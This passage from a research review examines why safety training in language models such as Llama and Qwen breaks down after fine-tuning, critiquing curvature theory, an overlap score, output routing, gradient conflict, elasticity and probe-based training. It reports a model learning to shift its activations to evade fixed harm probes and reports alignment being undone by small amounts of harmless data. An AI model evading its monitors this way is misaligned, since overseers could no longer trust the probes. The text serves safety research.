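Let g be the fine-tuning gradient at the start and H the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a time t, the weights have moved by

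−t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³

By the second condition, the t g term barely enters the sharp directions. By the third, the H g term does, and it contributes a movement of at least γt²/2 once each direction is weighted by its sharpness. The alignment loss is half the square of that movement:

alignment loss ≥ ½ (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8, approximately

Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16. A model could therefore seem unharmed for a while and then fail quickly, even though its weights changed smoothly. If the fine-tuning gradient points into the sharp directions from the start, the loss grows with t² instead.

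The printed proof has a gap because the formula ½ΔᵀFΔ leaves out an error on the order of the distance moved cubed. Early in training that distance is proportional to t, so the proof subtracts a t³ term from a t⁴ term, and for small t the t³ term is larger (at t = 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001). The gap may be repairable, because the t³ error disappears if the first gradient has exactly no effect on the probabilities of the desired answers. But the conditions allow a small effect. In that case the fourth-power growth can appear only in a period after the H g term has overtaken the t g term and before the whole approximation breaks down, and nobody has shown that real models have such a period.

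Springer and colleagues did not test the fourth-power law itself. They did not track alignment loss over training time, and they did not measure γ because doing so requires too much computation. Their claim that the degradation is inevitable holds only for models that meet the conditions, and their experiments checked just one of these, low-rank sensitivity.

The check on low-rank sensitivity is also weaker than it looks. The researchers compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers and estimated F from 100 safe answers. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some concentration was guaranteed. The eigenvalues did fall steeply within that limit, which is more informative, but the researchers did not run the same test on an ability unrelated to safety. That comparison matters because Ponkshe and colleagues found that the directions safety training changes most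 are important for other skills too.

### The overlap score

The more practical proposal in the paper is the *overlap score*. If d is the compressed change in a weight matrix after fine-tuning, then

overlap score = dᵀFd

This is the estimate of alignment loss from the Fisher matrix, apart from the factor of ½. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. They then gave the models 520 harmful requests and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The dataset "Alpaca, selected 100" consists of ordinary-looking instructions that He and others picked in 2024 because their gradients in Llama-2-7B-chat resembled those of harmful examples.

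| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Mathematics, random 100 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
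| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was high for the bad advice and the openly harmful answers, and substantially lower for the harmless datasets. It did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples from the harmless data, even though training on those examples made Llama about as harmful as training on bad medical advice did. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that compression noise or the variety of the Alpaca examples may explain the Alpaca result, and that LoRA may introduce new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix does not cover.

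The score's one miss in seven was on the selected Alpaca examples, the case where a developer most needs an internal measurement. A simple check of the content would have flagged only the other three of the four dangerous datasets. Anyone who reads the bad medical advice, for example, can see that it is bad.

The mathematics data also cast doubt on the overlap score. They brought the fully fine-tuned Qwen to 3.42, not far below the results for the dangerous datasets. If their overlap was as low as that of the other harmless data, the score reflected the type of dataset more than the damage it did. The mathematics data were also the most damaging of the three harmless sets for Qwen but the least damaging for Llama, so a measurement of the dataset alone could not have ranked the sets correctly for both models.

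A developer has to fine-tune the model before computing the score, because the formula uses the finished weight change. By then, the developer could test the model directly with the 520 requests. The paper nevertheless presents the score as a way to assess risk in advance, from the fine-tuning data and a Fisher matrix computed beforehand. Springer and colleagues also did not compare the score with a simpler one, such as the total size of the weight change.

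### Collapse after 100 harmless examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used larger models to investigate what harmless fine-tuning breaks. They started with the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and trained two further versions of each, one on 256 extra refusal examples and the other on about 10,000. Then they fine-tuned all three versions of each model on 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, and how full fine-tuning affected scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

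| Model | Unsafe before | After 100 examples, full | After 100 examples, LoRA | MMLU, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 68.6 → 55.0 |
| Llama, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 66.5 → 52.5 |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 63.1 → 47.2 |
| Qwen, original | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 74.3 → 69.7 |
| Qwen, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 74.0 → 70.9 |
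| Qwen, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 73.7 → 68.7 |

A second instruction dataset and a Llama model aligned with DPO gave similar results. A perfect refusal score before fine-tuning did not predict how safe a model would be afterwards. The models with 256 extra refusals started safer than the originals but ended up less safe.

Guo and colleagues describe the damage as mostly specific to safety, which fits Qwen better than Llama. The original Llama lost 13.6 points on MMLU, nearly a third of its advantage over guessing, which scores about 25. Training that does this much general harm could weaken refusals without affecting any special safety mechanism. Qwen lost only 4.6 points while its unsafe answers rose by 56 points, so it is better evidence that refusal is unusually fragile.

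### Gradient conflict

A common explanation for such failures is *gradient conflict*. As with the ripple effects of an edit, the effect depends on how the gradients align. If the gradient on a training example and the gradient of the safety loss point in opposing directions, learning the example makes the model less safe. Developers could then protect a model by leaving out the examples that conflict most.

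Guo and colleagues tested this with two published ranking methods, one by He and others and one by Guan and others. They fine-tuned the three Llama versions on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict.

| Llama version | Random 100 | Least conflict, He and others | Least conflict, Guan and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra refusals | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
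| 10,000 extra refusals | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The low-conflict examples did less damage in five of the six comparisons, by 9 to 29 percentage points. This suggests that gradient conflict contributes to the failure and is somewhat useful for ranking data. But more than half the answers were unsafe in every case, so low conflict is not a reliable sign of safety.

This result is compatible with the theory of turning gradients, since both rankings use gradients from before fine-tuning, which can go out of date as the weights change. It is also compatible with general damage from training too hard on too few examples.

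### The output-routing account

Guo and colleagues propose that the model keeps its internal signals for harm and refusal, but fine-tuning disrupts the last steps that turn those signals into a refusal. They call this *output routing* and offer it as an alternative to gradient conflict. It resembles the added-refusal model, with the damage between the refusal signal R and the output.

The first evidence comes from Fisher matrices for refusals and, as a control, for science questions. The sharpest direction in each block accounted for 49 percent of the measured sharpness for refusals and 27 percent for science. Extra safety training made the refusal directions about a hundred times flatter in most layers. After training on 100 harmless examples, the sharpness of one MLP weight matrix in the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science.

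These changes in sharpness may be a symptom of the failure. The sharpness estimate uses gradients on fixed refusal texts rather than on answers sampled from the model, so it depends on the probability the model assigns to those texts. In a model with a single adjustable score that sets its probability of refusing, p, the squared gradient on a fixed refusal is (1 − p)², whereas the true Fisher value is p(1 − p).

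| Probability of refusing | Estimate from fixed refusals | True Fisher value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

When refusal becomes unlikely, the estimate rises 8,100-fold, while the true value rises only about ninefold. The estimate therefore falls when a model learns to refuse and rises when it stops, even if nothing else about the curvature has changed. The 100 safety examples also came from the extra refusal training, so a large drop after that training is expected. This cannot fully explain the results, because sharpness kept falling in the middle layers after fine-tuning. But it could explain much of the difference between refusals and science questions, since accuracy on the science questions fell much less.

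The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and went higher. This is reasonable evidence that part of the refusal computation remained after fine-tuning.

Activation patching adds little evidence that the damage occurred in the last layer. When Guo and colleagues copied the last layer's output from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, it restored 96.9 percent of the aligned model's preference for refusal words. But after that layer, the model does little more than rescale the vector and convert it into token scores, so the patched model has to give nearly the same answer as the aligned model, wherever in the network the damage occurred. Copying only what the last layer adds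 to the residual stream, or only its weights, would test whether the damage is in that layer.

Refusals were easy to restore. After the 100-example fine-tuning, training on 10 safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry" cut unsafe answers from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the Llama model trained on 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the one trained on 10,000.

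The researchers conclude that the safety representations must have survived. The effect of the opening phrase doesn't show this, because Qi and colleagues got a similar effect in a base Llama model that had received no safety training. The 10 examples are better evidence, but the test didn't include as a control a similar model without safety training, which might also learn to refuse from 10 examples. The researchers checked the recovery with knowledge and reading tests, which would not necessarily show whether the model had begun refusing harmless requests.

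If sharpness causes the collapse, training methods that seek flat regions should prevent it. With 100 training examples, one such method lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 75.4 to 63.3 percent in the original Llama and from 63.6 to 32.7 percent in Qwen. LoRA worked far better and also preserved MMLU scores, perhaps only because it changed the models less. Its protection weakened with more data, and after 5,000 examples the original Llama gave unsafe answers to 44.8 percent of the requests. The rule of thumb that LoRA is safer than full fine-tuning would have worked well in these experiments, but it would have failed for the Qwen model that Springer and colleagues trained on mathematics.

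### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists another explanation, which Ji and others call *elasticity*. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment training, so on this account its influence dominates, and further fine-tuning quickly returns a model to its earlier behaviour. If this is right, even harmless fine-tuning should move a model back towards its behaviour at the end of pretraining.

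Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) could test this in *Alignment Pretraining* because they had trained their own models from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and differed in what their pretraining text said about AI. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other. The researchers then asked each model what an AI should do in thousands of invented situations, each with one aligned and one misaligned option.

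Before any post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time. The rate was 31 percent with filtered text, 51 percent with added synthetic documents about bad behaviour, and 9 percent with added synthetic documents about good behaviour. On questions about situations the synthetic documents had not covered, the documents about good behaviour lowered the rate from 40 to 6 percent, while those about bad behaviour made no difference.

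All the models then went through the same post-training, on about 4 billion tokens of conversation and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one pretrained with good examples. Pretraining therefore had a lasting influence, as Ji and others would expect. But the model that had read extra stories of bad AI ended up less misaligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text, so a model's score before post-training did not reliably predict its rank afterwards.

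To test for drift, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models stayed near their post-training levels instead of returning to their pretraining levels. This is good evidence against elasticity as a general rule. The evidence is weaker for the model with good examples, because its rate was low throughout and had little room to drift. Some of the fine-tuning data also had the same multiple-choice format as the test.

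In the previous experiments, 100 examples destroyed refusals in Llama and Qwen, but 728 million tokens hardly changed these choices. The studies differ in models, data and training settings, and they measure different behaviors. Choosing the better of two written options may be more durable than refusing a request, so "alignment" may be too broad a category for a single forecast.

A good starting score also did not protect the models from harmful data. All four became broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and no type of pretraining consistently did better than the others.

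### Is safety more durable when training targets the activations?

Ordinary safety training rewards outputs, so one might expect a more lasting change from training that acts on the model's internal representation of harm. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tried this. The researchers trained probes to recognise harmful answers from a model's activations, then trained the model to write answers that the probes would classify as harmless. For a probe score z, which is positive for harmful text, the loss on each token was

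max(0, 1 + z)

so training stopped pushing once z fell to −1. A second term kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

If the probes stayed fixed, the model learned to evade them. Its activations shifted to the side the probes classified as harmless, but its harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updating the probes after every step solved this. In a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed beforehand, training against a set of 16 updated probes lowered harmfulness from 0.76 to 0.05. The model also resisted adversarial suffixes and harmful opening words well. Suppressing refusal directions raised harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76 in the ordinary Llama chat model, but by only 0.04 in the probe-trained model. New probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless text about as well as before the training.

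The new safety looked robust by all these measures, but harmless fine-tuning undid it. After LoRA training on 400 ordinary conversations, the probe-trained model's harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83, as scored by a slightly different judge, while the ordinary chat model's rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. So neither resisting one kind of attack nor having a readable representation of harm predicted whether the model would resist another kind of attack.

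The comparison is not quite fair to training with probes. The probe-trained model started without refusals and got its safety from a small LoRA update, which later fine-tuning may have overridden. The researchers suggest this explanation but did not test it. A fairer control would be the same starting model with its refusals restored by ordinary safety training, also through a LoRA update. Both models would then be fine-tuned. The ranking of the probe-trained model and the ordinary chat model also depends on the data. When a fifth of the 400 conversations were harmful, the probe-trained model scored 0.66 and the chat model 0.86.

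The same study used probes for dishonesty to make Qwen3-14B more honest under pressure, raising its score from 0.47 to as much as 0.75. It did not test whether that gain survives further fine-tuning.

### Do the rankings hold?

A forecast also needs a stable outcome to predict. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets with four LoRA settings. They tested every run after each of five passes through the data, using 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks.

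Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes and then declined. At the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen was safer on average. A researcher who stopped after one pass would report damage that a developer who trained for accuracy might never see. The decline doesn't contradict the fourth-power law, which covers only early training, but it means the curve can't be extended to a finished model.

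The choice of benchmark could reverse a conclusion. After training on mathematics, the larger Llama was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Results also depended on which classifier judged the responses. Llama Guard checks for harmful content, while another classifier checks for compliance with the request. For the smallest Llama, harmfulness fell during training while compliance rose.

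Some apparent safety failures came from a change in answer format. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter began to answer harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, and gave one such Qwen model a harmfulness rate of 48.7 percent. An internal measurement that predicted this rate would be predicting that the model had stopped writing sentences, rather than that it had become less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring coherence alongside safety.

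They also tested SafeLoRA, a defence based on an internal measurement. It treats the weight difference between the base model and its aligned version as the safety directions, and projects a LoRA update onto those directions if the update differs too much from them. When the most accurate checkpoint was chosen for both methods, SafeLoRA gave lower harmfulness than ordinary LoRA in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, in one case by only 0.02 percentage points. On science questions, it raised the larger Qwen's harmfulness from 5.7 to 9.7 percent. If developers instead pick the SafeLoRA checkpoint with the lowest harmfulness, it is less harmful than LoRA in 15 of the 16, but this uses the same test to select the checkpoint and to score it.

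### Explanation and prediction

These accounts make some progress in explaining why alignment training fails. Gradient conflict is a partial cause, since reducing it reduced the damage, but safety also collapses when there is little conflict. The routing account's claim that parts of the refusal computation survive is plausible, but its claim that the fault lies in the last layer is poorly supported. The curvature theory could explain sudden failures after harmless training, though its central law is untested. Elasticity failed the one direct test discussed here, which used models that are small by current standards.

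Methods for predicting failure are less developed. The overlap score is available too late to forecast failure, and it missed the hardest case. Guo and colleagues also measured sharpness after the damage, and did not check whether measuring it beforehand would have shown which models would collapse most. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o changed before the model's answers did, which makes it a promising early warning, but Wang and colleagues had selected it partly using the same misaligned models it was then used to identify.

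The simplest method has come closest to a successful forecast. Springer and colleagues trained newer models on 100 Alpaca examples that He and others had earlier chosen using Llama-2-7B-chat, without access to the newer models' results. The chosen examples did more damage than random ones in three of four cases. The difference was large for the fully fine-tuned Llama (3.70 against 1.76), and the exception was Llama with LoRA (1.18 against 1.31). A developer can use this kind of ranking to identify riskier examples, but not to certify the rest as safe, because random and even low-conflict examples can also break a model's alignment.

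A fuller test would fix the formula and the warning threshold first, then apply them to new models before fine-tuning or after its first few steps. It would include LoRA and full fine-tuning, several judges and a check for coherence. The formula would also have to predict failure better than both the size of the weight change and an early checkpoint's responses to a short list of harmful requests.
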